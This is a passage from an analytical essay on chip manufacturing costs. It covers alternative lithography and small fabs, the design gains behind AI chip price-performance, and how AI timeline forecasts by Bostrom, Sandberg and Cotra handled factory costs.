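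That accuracy refers to calculations, not manufacturing. Schofield and colleagues report that about 97 percent of attempts to incorporate an arsenic atom succeed. That is excellent for a laboratory, but if a chip had 100 billion transistors and each needed one arsenic atom, about three billion would lack one. The repairs in step 3 fix mistakes in the hydrogen layer, but there is no established way to move a misplaced dopant.

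### How many tips a chip would need

In its most precise mode, a tip removes about 100 atoms a second. The time it needs for one layer of a chip is:

time = transistors × atoms removed per transistor ÷ atoms removed per second

At the density projected earlier for 2 nm logic, a transistor takes up about 3,300 square nanometres. The silicon surface has 6.8 atoms per square nanometre, so clearing half of that area would remove about 11,000 hydrogen atoms. Even at a rounded 10,000 atoms per transistor, one tip would need 10 trillion seconds, or about 317,000 years, for a chip of 100 billion transistors. The table also shows two far more favourable cases.

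| Atoms removed per transistor | Time with one tip | Tips needed to finish in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 years | 280,000 |
| 100 | 3,200 years | 28 million |
| 10,000 | 317,000 years | 2.8 billion |

The chip would have an area of about 3.3 square centimetres, so 2.8 billion tips would have to sit about 340 nm apart. In *Highly parallel scanning tunneling microscope based hydrogen depassivation lithography* (2018), Randall, Owen and colleagues thought that about 10,000 tips per square centimetre was achievable, which would put them 100 micrometres apart. A 300 mm wafer would then have 7 million tips. At 100 atoms a second each, they would need about ten years to pattern one layer, compared with 18 seconds for an EUV machine. The researchers said that even this many tips wouldn't make the method competitive for consumer electronics.

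Joseph Lyding of the University of Illinois, one of the method's inventors, says that a higher current and a lower voltage can raise a tip's writing speed to 1,000 nm a second without losing resolution. That is 50 to 100 times the usual speed and would cut the ten years to five to ten weeks. However, he estimates that EUV is eleven orders of magnitude faster than a single tip.

In November 2025, Silicon Quantum Computing patterned 250,000 qubit registers in eight hours of actual production, according to eeNews Europe's *SQC launches Quantum Twins for physics and chemistry simulation*. At that rate, about nine a second, patterning alone would take 365 years for 100 billion registers.

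EUV light can also remove the hydrogen, over a whole area at once. But Schofield and colleagues put the dose at up to 18,000 joules per square centimetre, hundreds of thousands of times what a normal resist needs. With the roughly 6 watts that reach the wafer in current machines, each square centimetre would take up to about 50 minutes. Using EUV would also require the expensive machine that the method was supposed to replace.

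### Writing the template instead of the chip

Zyvex's more practical plan is to use the slow tips only to make nanoimprint templates. After a tip writes the pattern, titanium dioxide grows only on the bare silicon and protects it while an etching tool cuts away the rest.

Zyvex Labs' *Atomically-Precise Nano-Imprint Lithography* reports that in September 2024 Zyvex wrote a pattern that repeated every 7.7 nm. The research centre imec had printed the same pattern with a high-NA EUV machine, with a repeat of 19 nm. Zyvex's pattern was in the hydrogen layer, however, and etching it into silicon loses some detail. Zyvex's first templates, made about ten years earlier, had features of 8 to 10 nm. In *Fabrication of Atomically-precise Nanoimprint Masks by STM Lithography*, Owen, Fuchs and colleagues report etched features below 10 nm. They give the next step as making a quartz copy, which nanoimprint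 machines need.

Zyvex wants each tip to sweep back and forth over its own square, switching on where the pattern requires it. If the tips are 100 micrometres apart and each line is 0.768 nm wide, every tip has to travel about 13 metres. At 2 micrometres a second, the top speed Zyvex gives, that takes 75 days. All the tips work at the same time, so a larger template with more tips would take no longer.

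Seventy-five days might be tolerable for a template that a company could copy and use for a year, but the tips don't exist yet. In the 2025 roadmap, Zyvex's James Owen and two colleagues describe the next step as going from one tip to two, followed by a small array of perhaps four or nine. A sharper template also wouldn't solve nanoimprint's problems with alignment and trapped particles.

### DNA and carbon nanotubes

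DNA can position components without a tip. A strand of DNA binds best to a strand with the matching sequence, so a chemist can attach one sequence to a component, put the matching sequence at a chosen point on a folded DNA scaffold, and mix the two in water. Billions of copies assemble at once, so speed is not the main obstacle.

Errors are a bigger problem. If each component has a 99 percent chance of landing correctly, a group of 1,000 has only a 0.004 percent chance of having no errors. The scaffolds also have to be put in the right places on the wafer and wired together, which so far has required lithography. In 2004, Jurvetson mentioned DNA-directed assembly of carbon nanotubes as a research project. Researchers have since used DNA to make individual transistors, but they are still very far from making a processor this way.

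Carbon nanotube circuits made without DNA have got much further. Nanotubes are tubes of carbon atoms about a nanometre wide that can replace silicon as the part of a transistor that switches. Physics World's *Carbon nanotube 16-bit microprocessor takes computing beyond silicon* describes one of the largest nanotube circuits, a microprocessor from MIT and the chipmaker Analog Devices with more than 14,000 transistors. A chip of 100 billion transistors has seven million times as many. A later AI chip from Peking University has only 3,000 transistors but uses just 295 microwatts, according to Live Science's *Specialist 'carbon nanotube' AI chip built by Chinese scientists*.

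In 2023 Peking University reported nanotube transistors that were as closely spaced as those in 10 nm silicon chips and performed better. The university has also stacked nanotube transistors on top of each other, though TrendForce describes only small test circuits, including a five-stage ring oscillator.

Scaling up is hard partly because some nanotubes conduct like metals, and a transistor made from one can't switch off properly. If one tube in 10,000 were metallic and each transistor used a single tube, a chip with 100 billion transistors would have 10 million bad ones. Even if manufacturers solve this, nanotubes probably won't make fabs much cheaper. The MIT team made its processor with standard industry processes, so it was using a new material in the existing kind of factory.

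### Very small factories

Japan's Minimal Fab instead keeps silicon and shrinks the factory. It processes wafers 12.5 mm across, one at a time, in small machines that share a common design, and it needs no clean room. The national research institute AIST says this cuts costs to between a hundredth and a thousandth of the usual level. SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020) gives a starting price of $5.8 million.

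A minimal fab writes patterns directly onto the wafer, so customers don't have to buy masks. According to Frost & Sullivan's *Minimal Fab Technology*, owners can run it for as many hours as they like, whereas a conventional fab has to run around the clock to pay for itself. But the report also says that difficulty in printing finer lines is holding back adoption. Shen's *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent* reports that the Japanese government revived the technology in 2024 to train engineers.

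InchFab, an American start-up, sells production lines about the size of a shipping container for $5 million to $15 million. TechRadar's *Just imagine what could get done* reports that the company tried one-inch and two-inch wafers before settling on four-inch ones, partly because one-inch wafers are hard to buy. Its customers make small numbers of sensors, medical devices and aerospace parts.

Atomic Semi, now called Fab2, is more ambitious. The chip designer Jim Keller founded it in 2022 with Sam Zeloof, who as a teenager had made chips with features of about 300 nm in his parents' garage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*, Fab2 makes all its own tools, including the pumps and valves, and plans to mass-produce entire fabs. It reportedly raised $15 million in 2023. By comparison, Musk's planned Terafab in Texas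 could cost up to $119 billion.

Fab2 uses electron beams, which are slow, but this hardly matters on a small enough chip. With the single 10-nanoamp beam and the dose used in the earlier example, one layer of a one-square-millimetre chip takes 15 seconds. Forty layers take ten minutes, so an engineer could plausibly have a prototype within hours, but a million such chips would take the same beam 19 years.

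### Why a cheap factory can make expensive transistors

Comparing a Minimal Fab with the $28 billion fab used earlier shows that the cost of building a factory is a poor guide to the cost of computing. The small factory's output in the table, ten wafers an hour, day and night, is only a guess. Its chips are given the density of those on the 1997 wafer of Pentium processors from Moore's talk, whose features were close in size to those Zeloof made in the garage. Both factories are assumed to run for five years and to produce only working chips.

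| | 2 nm fab | Minimal Fab |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $28 billion | $5.8 million |
| Wafers a month | 50,000 | 7,300 |
| Wafer area | 707 cm² | 1.2 cm² |
| Capital cost per cm² of silicon | $13 | $11 |
| Transistors per cm² | 30 billion | 4.2 million |
| Capital cost per billion transistors | $0.43 | $2,600 |

On these assumptions, the small factory costs nearly 5,000 times less and makes silicon slightly more cheaply, but its transistors cost about 6,000 times as much, almost entirely because they are less densely packed. If the factory finished only one wafer an hour, its transistors would cost 60,000 times as much. Better lithography wouldn't completely solve the problem, because a chip of 100 billion transistors at 2 nm density needs 3.3 square centimetres and wouldn't fit on a half-inch wafer.

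InchFab's founder, Mitchell Hsing, says critics of small wafers overlook how much of a factory's capacity its owner uses. He has a point, since a half-empty fab is very expensive. He also says InchFab can often match the prices of a foundry that uses 8-inch wafers, but that applies to specialised products. Running the large fab in the table at half capacity would double its cost per transistor, and the small fab's cost would still be about 3,000 times higher.

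Many customers don't care about cost per transistor. A company that needs 500 pressure sensors wants the lowest total bill, and a small factory can save it the cost of masks and the wait for a slot at a foundry. Small factories could also help new companies test ideas and train engineers. These are good reasons to build them, but small factories don't make large amounts of computing cheaper.

### What would show that they can compete

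Fab2's best hope is that making thousands of identical fabs will lower their price, as mass production has done for many other goods. The approach should be judged by the full cost of a working chip, including labour and failed chips, in a product that sells by the million, rather than by the price of the factory or the speed of making a prototype. If a group of small fabs could sell such a chip for less than a foundry charges for one with the same performance, the case for giant fabs would be much weaker.

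The most informative result for scanning probes would be a complete nanoimprint template that thousands of tips can write in days or weeks and that prints working chips with good yields. More impressive images from a single tip would add little, since their precision is not in doubt. Self-assembled circuits would first have to reach millions of connected devices, with few enough faults for spare devices to cover. They would also have to work without a leading-edge fab to prepare the wafer, or the chipmaker would have to pay for both the factory and the chemistry.

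## Can computing improve if transistors stop getting cheaper?

Transistors may have stopped getting cheaper at 2 nm, and no cheaper kind of factory is close to changing that. But chip designers can get more computation out of the same number of transistors. The research group Epoch AI calculates that computing power per dollar in AI chips grew about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Much of that gain came when buyers switched from Nvidia's H100 to its Blackwell chips. TSMC makes both on versions of the same 5 nm-class process.

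### Four measures of progress

Four quantities rose together for so long that people often treat them as one:

- transistors per chip, which Moore's law counts
- cost per transistor
- price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys
- installed computing power, the combined capacity of all the chips in use

Computing can improve even if transistors stop getting cheaper. A company that joins two chips in one package doubles the number of transistors at roughly double the cost, so each transistor costs about the same. Installed computing power grows whenever buyers add chips faster than they scrap old ones, even if the chips never improve.

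Price-performance depends on the cost of a transistor and on two other things:

price-performance = computation per transistor × transistors per dollar of manufacturing cost × (manufacturing cost ÷ selling price)

Factory costs directly affect only the middle term. Better designs raise the first, and competition raises the last. If manufacturing is a quarter of the price of an AI processor, as Bajarin estimates, selling at cost would quadruple performance per dollar, but that gain could not be repeated. Google already avoids some of this markup by designing its own chips. Epoch finds that Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much computing power per dollar as an H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. It warns that this comparison overstates Google's advantage, because the TPU figure uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not a market price.

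### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, estimated how much of the increase in the speed of Nvidia's chips came from better manufacturing. He showed that a single chip's speed at inference, or running a trained AI model, rose from 3.94 trillion operations a second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion about ten years later. He attributed the gain to four sources. The shares in the table use logarithms, so a fourfold gain counts twice as much as a twofold one.

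| Source | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | about 16-fold | 40 percent |
| More complex instructions | about 12.5-fold | 37 percent |
| Process technology, from 28 nm to 5 nm | about 2.5-fold | 13 percent |
| Sparsity | about 2-fold | 10 percent |

The four factors multiply to 1,000, which matches the chart.

The gain from number formats came from replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so using a quarter of the bits takes about a sixteenth of the work. Dally's energy figures for an old 45 nm process show about the same ratio, with 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 32-bit multiplication and 0.2 for an 8-bit one. Going from 8 bits to 4 could give another factor of four, and Blackwell chips can already calculate in 4 bits. After that, only two halvings remain before each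 number is a single bit. Short formats also cause large rounding errors. In Dally's example, rounding to a 4-bit integer can cause an error of 33 percent, though a logarithmic format reduces the worst error to 9 percent.

Complex instructions save energy because a chip uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode each instruction, according to Dally's figures. A simple multiply-and-add does only 1.5 picojoules of useful work, so 95 percent of the energy is overhead. An instruction that multiplies small matrices does 160 picojoules of useful work with the same overhead, which is then only 16 percent of the total. Removing that overhead would let the chip do just 1.2 times as much work with the same energy.

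With sparsity, developers set two of every four weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to zero, and the chip skips them, which halves the calculation. Without sparsity, the gain since 2012 is about 500-fold. To double the speed again this way, developers would have to set half of the remaining weights to zero, and zeroing more weights eventually makes the model worse.

Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's account of the talk, confirms that the 2.5-fold gain covers the whole move from 28 nm to 5 nm. Dally's slides don't show how he separated this gain from the others, and the figure probably understates the contribution of manufacturing. Based on the density figures given earlier, a 5 nm chip can hold at least eight times as many transistors as a 28 nm chip of the same area, and the new matrix circuits needed that space. Crediting manufacturing with an eightfold gain would raise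 its share to 30 percent, with design still accounting for a 125-fold improvement.

Even without better transistors, performance could rise nearly tenfold if chips gained another fourfold from number formats, 1.2-fold from instructions and twofold from sparsity. If speed kept doubling every year, as it did in the decade Dally described, those gains would last a little over three years. This estimate is rough because it leaves out ideas that nobody has had yet. Dally was optimistic, and also expected gains from better memory and communication circuits.

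### When specialised chips stop improving

Dally's figures show why a chip designed for one task can be much better than a general-purpose processor. An Arm processor uses about 250 picojoules to carry out a 16-bit addition instruction, but the addition itself needs only 0.032. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, by Dally, Turakhia and Han, describes a genomics accelerator that pieces together long stretches of DNA up to 15,000 times faster than an ordinary processor. Most of the speed-up in such designs comes from doing many operations at once, which takes more transistors. Programmers also usually have to change the application to suit the chip.

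A designer can switch from a general-purpose chip to a specialised one only once. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff tested how much specialised chips improve after that switch. They used data on more than 2,600 processors to estimate how much faster a chip should get from more and better transistors alone, then divided each chip's actual gain by that estimate.

| Type of chip | Total gain | Gain beyond what transistors explain |
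|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, speed per unit of chip area | 510-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Video decoding, speed | up to 64-fold | none for the best chips |
| Graphics, frame rates in three games, 2011 to 2017 | 4-fold to 6-fold | 0.95-fold to 1.4-fold |

Fuchs and Wentzlaff conclude that specialised chips will reach a limit some time after transistors stop improving. Their results look very different from Dally's, partly because they attribute the gains from fitting more circuits on a chip to manufacturing. The tasks differ too. A Bitcoin calculation with one wrong bit is useless, so chip designers can't save work by rounding. Neural networks tolerate rounding and missing weights, which makes AI an unusually favourable case for specialised chips.

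### Memory, packages and stacked chips

For many programs, faster arithmetic is already of little use because the chip spends its time waiting for data. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, but it can fetch only 3.4 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. To reach its peak speed, it has to perform nearly 600 operations on each byte it fetches. A program that performs only 100 operations per byte runs at 17 percent of that speed. Faster arithmetic wouldn't help that program, but doubling the memory speed would make it twice as fast.

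The gap between arithmetic speed and memory has been widening. An older study, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows 20-fold in ten years, and memory capacity and bandwidth grow less than sixfold.

Moving memory closer to the arithmetic circuits saves energy as well as time. In Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number takes 640 picojoules from a separate memory chip, 50 from a large memory on the same chip and 5 from a small one beside those circuits. Designers therefore stack memory chips and place the stack next to the processor. But the blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* points out that each extra layer costs more than the last because errors accumulate, and is slower because it is further from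 the processor. Beyond some height, adding another layer is no longer worth the cost.

Joining several small chips in one package can make working transistors cheaper even if the manufacturing process stays the same. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield formula used earlier gives 45 percent for an 8 cm² chip and 90 percent for a 1 cm² chip. A manufacturer that tests the small chips and joins eight good ones therefore needs half as much silicon for the same working area. Halving the size of the small chips would save only another 5 percent. The real saving is smaller, because the package costs money and makers can often sell a large chip with its faulty parts switched off.

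Stacking layers of transistors on one wafer runs into the problem described earlier: every layer needs its own set of passes through the machines. Suppose a wafer costs B before the first layer, each layer costs L and adds T transistors, and a share y of chips survives each layer. With n layers:

cost per working transistor = (B + n × L) ÷ (n × T × yⁿ)

Moore described the same trade-off in 1965. If the fixed cost B is 20 percent of the cost of a one-layer wafer, the cost per layer L is 80 percent and the yield per layer y is 95 percent, a second layer makes transistors 5 percent cheaper. With four layers they are only 1 percent cheaper than in a single layer, and with five they cost more. A manufacturer can limit the yield losses by making the layers separately and bonding tested chips together, but it still has to pay for every layer. Stacking therefore does much more to shorten the distance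 data travels than to lower the cost of a transistor.

### Price-performance and energy

The 49 percent annual gain in AI chip price-performance (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent) means a doubling every 1.7 years. Price-performance grew only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips took over. Epoch also compares the GB300 with Nvidia's P100 of 2016. The newer chip costs 5.5 times as much after inflation but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing power. Over nine years, that is also a gain of 49 percent a year.

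Epoch multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that halves its precision and doubles its speed shows no improvement. On that measure, Dally's thousandfold gain is about 250-fold. The trend is therefore not just a result of lower precision, but it uses peak speeds and leaves out the price of the server around the chip.

Peak speed understates progress for some work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power was doing about 1.8 times as much of this work, presumably because of better memory, connections and software. According to Dally's talk, software alone made the A100, the H100's predecessor, up to 2.5 times faster on standard training tests.

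Energy efficiency is improving more slowly. Epoch AI's older hardware study found that it doubled every three years for AI chips, or about 26 percent a year. Efficiency rose at a roughly similar rate in the largest AI supercomputers, where Epoch found that performance grew 2.5-fold a year while power use about doubled.

If both trends continued for ten years, a dollar would buy 54 times as much computing power, but a unit of electricity would provide only ten times as much. Each dollar's worth of chips would then use more than five times as much electricity. An H100 that runs non-stop at 700 watts for five years uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $2,450, or 9 percent of the chip's 2025 price of $26,000. Ten years later, electricity would cost about half as much as the chips, even before cooling, so cheaper chips would do less to lower the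 total cost of computing.

### Buying more chips

Most of the recent growth in AI computing power has come from higher spending. The spending figures below are yearly totals of Epoch's quarterly estimates, in 2025 dollars. The growth in computing power sold is the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in price-performance.

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | $39 billion to $120 billion (3.1-fold) | $120 billion to $196 billion (1.6-fold) | 5.0-fold |
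| Computing power per dollar | 1.2-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Computing power sold | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold | about 12-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about two-thirds of the growth and better value for one-third. In the second year, though, better value contributed more.

By January 2026 the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If price-performance improves by 49 percent a year, 2.5-fold growth would require spending to rise by about 68 percent a year.

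Spending can't grow that fast for long. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US investment in data centres, computer hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the boom. If that investment grew 68 percent a year and GDP grew 5 percent, it would reach 10 percent of GDP in a little over four years.

If spending and price-performance both stopped growing, installed computing power would keep rising for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, which means buyers added twice the amount installed at the start of the year. If they kept adding that much every year, the stock would grow by 67 percent in the first year and 40 percent in the second. If each chip lasted five years, the stock would level off at about 3.3 times its size at the end of 2025.

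### Programs left in the slow lane

Improvements in computing for AI may not benefit other users. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) argue that the cycle in which chip sales pay for better chips depended on almost everyone using the same kind of processor. As general-purpose processors improve more slowly, the largest users switch to specialised chips, and their spending no longer helps pay for better general-purpose ones.

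Designing a specialised chip is worthwhile only if the company makes enough of them. A buyer who chooses a specialised chip misses out on improvements in general-purpose chips, but this matters less when those improvements are slow.

| Advantage of the specialised chip | Chips needed when ordinary processors improve 48 percent a year | Chips needed at 8 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times faster | 83,000 | 15,000 |
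| Twice as fast | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

Improving by 48 percent a year, the rate at the peak of Moore's law, gives a 50-fold improvement over ten years, while improving by 8 percent a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, gives about a twofold one. Some programs are stuck with the slower rate because their calculations have to happen one after another, or because they have too few users to pay for a specialised chip. Thompson and Spanuth put the fixed cost of a leading-edge specialised chip at about $80 million in 2018, or $5,300 a chip for a run of 15,000. At the $725 million that IBS estimates for a 2 nm design, the fixed cost would be about $48,000 a chip for the same run.

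Later data show a similar split. *KHARMA* (2024), a paper on software that simulates matter around black holes, estimates that the speed of a single general-purpose processor core has grown about 9 percent a year since 2008. Graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI, improved by about 40 percent a year between 2006 and 2023. Over ten years, these rates give a 2.3-fold gain for the processor core and a 30-fold gain for graphics processors.

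Thompson and Spanuth were too pessimistic about whether the industry could afford new fabs. They projected that by 2026 to 2032, building one fab for each process generation would cost as much per year as the whole industry earned, so they argued that chipmakers would have to slow down before then. In 2026 a $28 billion fab costs less than 2 percent of that year's forecast chip sales. Thompson and Spanuth expected specialised chips to undermine the cycle in which chip sales fund new fabs, but these chips now pay for much of it, since TSMC makes AI chips and general-purpose processors in the same fabs. Programs that can't use many processor cores at once still gain little from those fabs.

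### If chips reach a final design

*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that engineers will run out of worthwhile changes in perhaps 30 years, after which the price of computing will stay roughly constant. The industry has already tried and rejected many alternatives, and the remaining ones have serious flaws. Analogue circuits make errors when the temperature changes. Optical components are 10 to 100 times larger than transistors, but they are the post's most promising candidate because light can carry many signals at once.

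Past failures to replace silicon are weaker evidence than the post suggests, because for decades any rival had to catch up with chips that were improving by as much as 48 percent a year. By Thompson and Spanuth's reasoning, a new technology has a much better chance once silicon stops improving.

Even a chip design that was never replaced would get cheaper at first. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) argues that the end of Moore's law would cut manufacturing costs, because chipmakers would replace equipment less often and spend far less on developing new processes. The blog post adds that other countries would catch up with the leaders in about ten years and that competition would push prices down.

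Using fab equipment for longer could make transistors at most 2.5 times cheaper. The earlier estimate of about $15,600 for a wafer from a $28 billion fab spreads the fab's price over five years. Running the fab for ten years lowers this to about $10,900. However long the fab lasts, staff, materials and power still cost about $6,200 a wafer, which limits the saving. The price-performance of AI chips improves by 2.5 times in a little over two years.

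## What forecasts of AI have assumed about factory costs

Many AI forecasters estimate how much computation a human-level system would need, then extrapolate the price of computing to work out when somebody could afford it. Factory costs can affect both the price of computing and the supply of chips, but most forecasters have mentioned them only briefly or left them out.

### Bostrom's footnote

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated that the human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹², so supercomputer speeds would have to double about 6 times to reach the lower figure and about 16 times to reach the higher one. Bostrom assumed that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months and expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015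 and 2024.

Bostrom mentioned factories only in a note. He wrote that a modern one "may cost over $2 billion", that the industry was spending $20 billion to $30 billion a year on research and development, and that progress could slow if funding levelled out, "as it sooner or later will". He didn't estimate when that would happen or adjust his dates for it. But he thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 15 years, or after 2012, and his own dates for the higher figure were later than that. For such dates, he thought forecasters would have to ask what was physically possible and accept more uncertainty.

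The hardware dates held up well anyway. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure by October 2005. In the late 1990s, the US government ordered a machine that would do 3 × 10¹² operations a second for $94 million. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, lists Japan's 2020 supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second for roughly $1 billion. Between the two machines, computing power per dollar rose about 12,500-fold, doubling every 1.7 years before adjusting for inflation. That is only a little slower than Bostrom assumed.

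Funding for factories hasn't levelled off yet either, since TSMC alone plans to spend about $62 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026.

### The brain emulation roadmap

Ten years later, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated when computers could run a detailed software copy of a human brain. They found that computing power per dollar rose tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. Extending both trends gave the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough:

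| What the copy has to simulate | Operations per second | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire and connect | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Proteins | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

All these dates assume that Moore's law continues unchanged, even though Sandberg and Bostrom discussed in an appendix how it might end. They thought a technical dead end was less likely than a weakening of the market feedback that pays for better chips. They listed "rising production facility costs" among the possible causes of that weakening, along with lower demand and long development times. They also saw a reason for optimism, since only about 15 percent of people owned a computer and the market still had plenty of room to grow.

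The supercomputer dates are about seven years too early by the roadmap's own price formula. They are based on Roadrunner, a 2008 machine that cost about $100 million, not $1 million. At a tenfold gain every 3.7 years, making up that hundredfold difference takes 7.4 years, so the 2019 date should have been 2026.

Actual prices in 2025 fell between the two trends. At $26,000 each, $1 million bought about 38 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

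| What $1 million buys in 2025 | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Supercomputer trend | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| H100 chips, 8-bit numbers | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| H100 chips, 64-bit numbers | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Ordinary computer trend | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

The slower trend was nearly right when measured with 64-bit numbers, which supercomputer rankings use. Nobody knows what precision a brain emulation would need, but if it could use 8-bit numbers, the faster trend was too high by a factor of about five.

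*Slowing Moore's Law* did consider factory costs, and suggested that a leading-edge fab might cost $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s, well before many of the roadmap's dates. That now looks too early. If a fab costs $28 billion in 2026 and the price doubles every twelve years after inflation, it will reach $100 billion in about 2048. The essay also argued that an end to hardware progress would hurt brain emulation more than AI designed from scratch, because better algorithms could make up for slower chips in designed AI but probably not in emulation. Expensive fabs might therefore affect both when AI arrives and which kind arrives first.

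### What a floor under the price does to the dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the fixed trends with 100,000 simulated futures. Each run uses random values for how detailed the emulation has to be, the budget (between $1 million and $1 billion), and how long the scanning and neuroscience take. It also fits a curve to a random sample of past computing prices. In the main model this curve is S-shaped, so computing eventually stops getting cheaper.

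The economist Robin Hanson objected to an early version of the model, in which computing costs came close to a permanent floor by about 2040 and budgets never grew. Hanson could accept that prices might fall more slowly, but found it very implausible that artificial computing would soon permanently stop getting cheaper while still far more expensive than a brain. A fixed limit on budgets also seemed to imply that economic growth would stop.

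Sandberg later tried newer price data and a curve with no floor. The median dates cover only the runs that succeed.

| Price of computing | Median date | Runs in which hardware is never good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a floor, older data | 2059 | 51 percent |
| Reaches a floor, newer data | 2064 | 20 percent |
| Falls exponentially with no floor | 2115 | none |

Adding a floor produces futures in which emulation comes fairly early or not at all. Counterintuitively, the median date is fifty years earlier with a floor than without one, partly because the median leaves out runs that fail. With the older data, most runs fail, so a median over all runs would not exist. The S-shaped curve can also follow the rapid gains after 2000 before it flattens, while the exponential curve follows the slower average of the whole record.

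Hanson's point about budgets implies that a floor on the price of computing would cause a long delay but not a permanent halt. If computing is ten times too expensive when its price reaches the floor, budgets that grow with an economy expanding 3 percent a year would take 78 years to grow enough. If it is a thousand times too expensive, they would take 234 years. Sandberg accepted in the later version that a rich enough civilisation might pay the price.

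If factory costs ended the development of new process generations, chip prices would fall somewhat as owners paid off their equipment, then settle at something like Sandberg's floor. The model can't show where that floor would be, because with the newer data its 90 percent range for computing power per dollar in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude.

### Cotra's price forecast

By the mid-2010s the price trend had become doubtful. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the cheapest hardware was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century. In a 2016 review of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser listed an end to Moore's law among the possible disruptions. But he put very little weight on hardware extrapolation, partly because estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many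 orders of magnitude and partly because most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines still relied on a price trend, but in more detail. It estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, then asked when somebody could afford it. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, the amount available in any year is the product of three things:

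available computation = computation per dollar × spending on the largest training run × progress in algorithms

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold, which takes about 50 years. Cotra also assumed that spending could rise to 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. The median date for affordable training was about 2052.

The 2.5-year figure was a compromise between two trends. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* quotes Cotra's reasoning that prices had halved every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018, but every one to two years over a much longer period before that. Cotra thought the slowdown probably reflected diminishing returns in chipmaking, but didn't want to extrapolate from ten slow years to the next fifty. A new Nvidia chip also seemed much better than the last one. The post calls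 these arguments weak and gives about an 80 percent chance that the hardware forecast was too optimistic.

So far it has been too pessimistic. Halving every 2.5 years would give a 12-fold gain in nine years, but Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia's chips from 2016 and 2025 gives 37-fold. One reader had suggested in reply to the post that computing for AI might beat the general trend for about ten years, thanks to specialised chips and lower precision. That is roughly what happened, although Epoch AI's figure excludes the gain from lower precision.

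For the first twenty years, *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks down how prices could improve 144-fold:

| Source of improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Better transistors | 3-fold |
| Chips designed for AI | 6-fold |
| Research costs spread over more years | 2-fold |
| Purchase price of a chip spread over more years of use | 2-fold |
| Larger production runs and more specialisation | 2-fold |

Only the first of these clearly needs new process generations. Without it, the gain would be 48-fold, and prices would reach any given level at most about four years later. The loss is probably larger than this, because chips designed for AI also need room for extra circuits. Even so, more than half of the improvement forecast over twenty years, measured on a logarithmic scale, could still happen if nobody ever built a more advanced fab. Two of the gains would depend on slower progress, because companies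 can spread their costs over more years only if chips become obsolete more slowly.

Rising factory costs are a much bigger problem for the later decades of the forecast. After a 144-fold gain, reaching the forecast's ceiling would take another 7,000-fold gain. That would require many more process generations or a new kind of hardware, and somebody would have to pay for the factories. The chip engineer who calculated when one fab would cost as much as the world produces was objecting to this part of the forecast.

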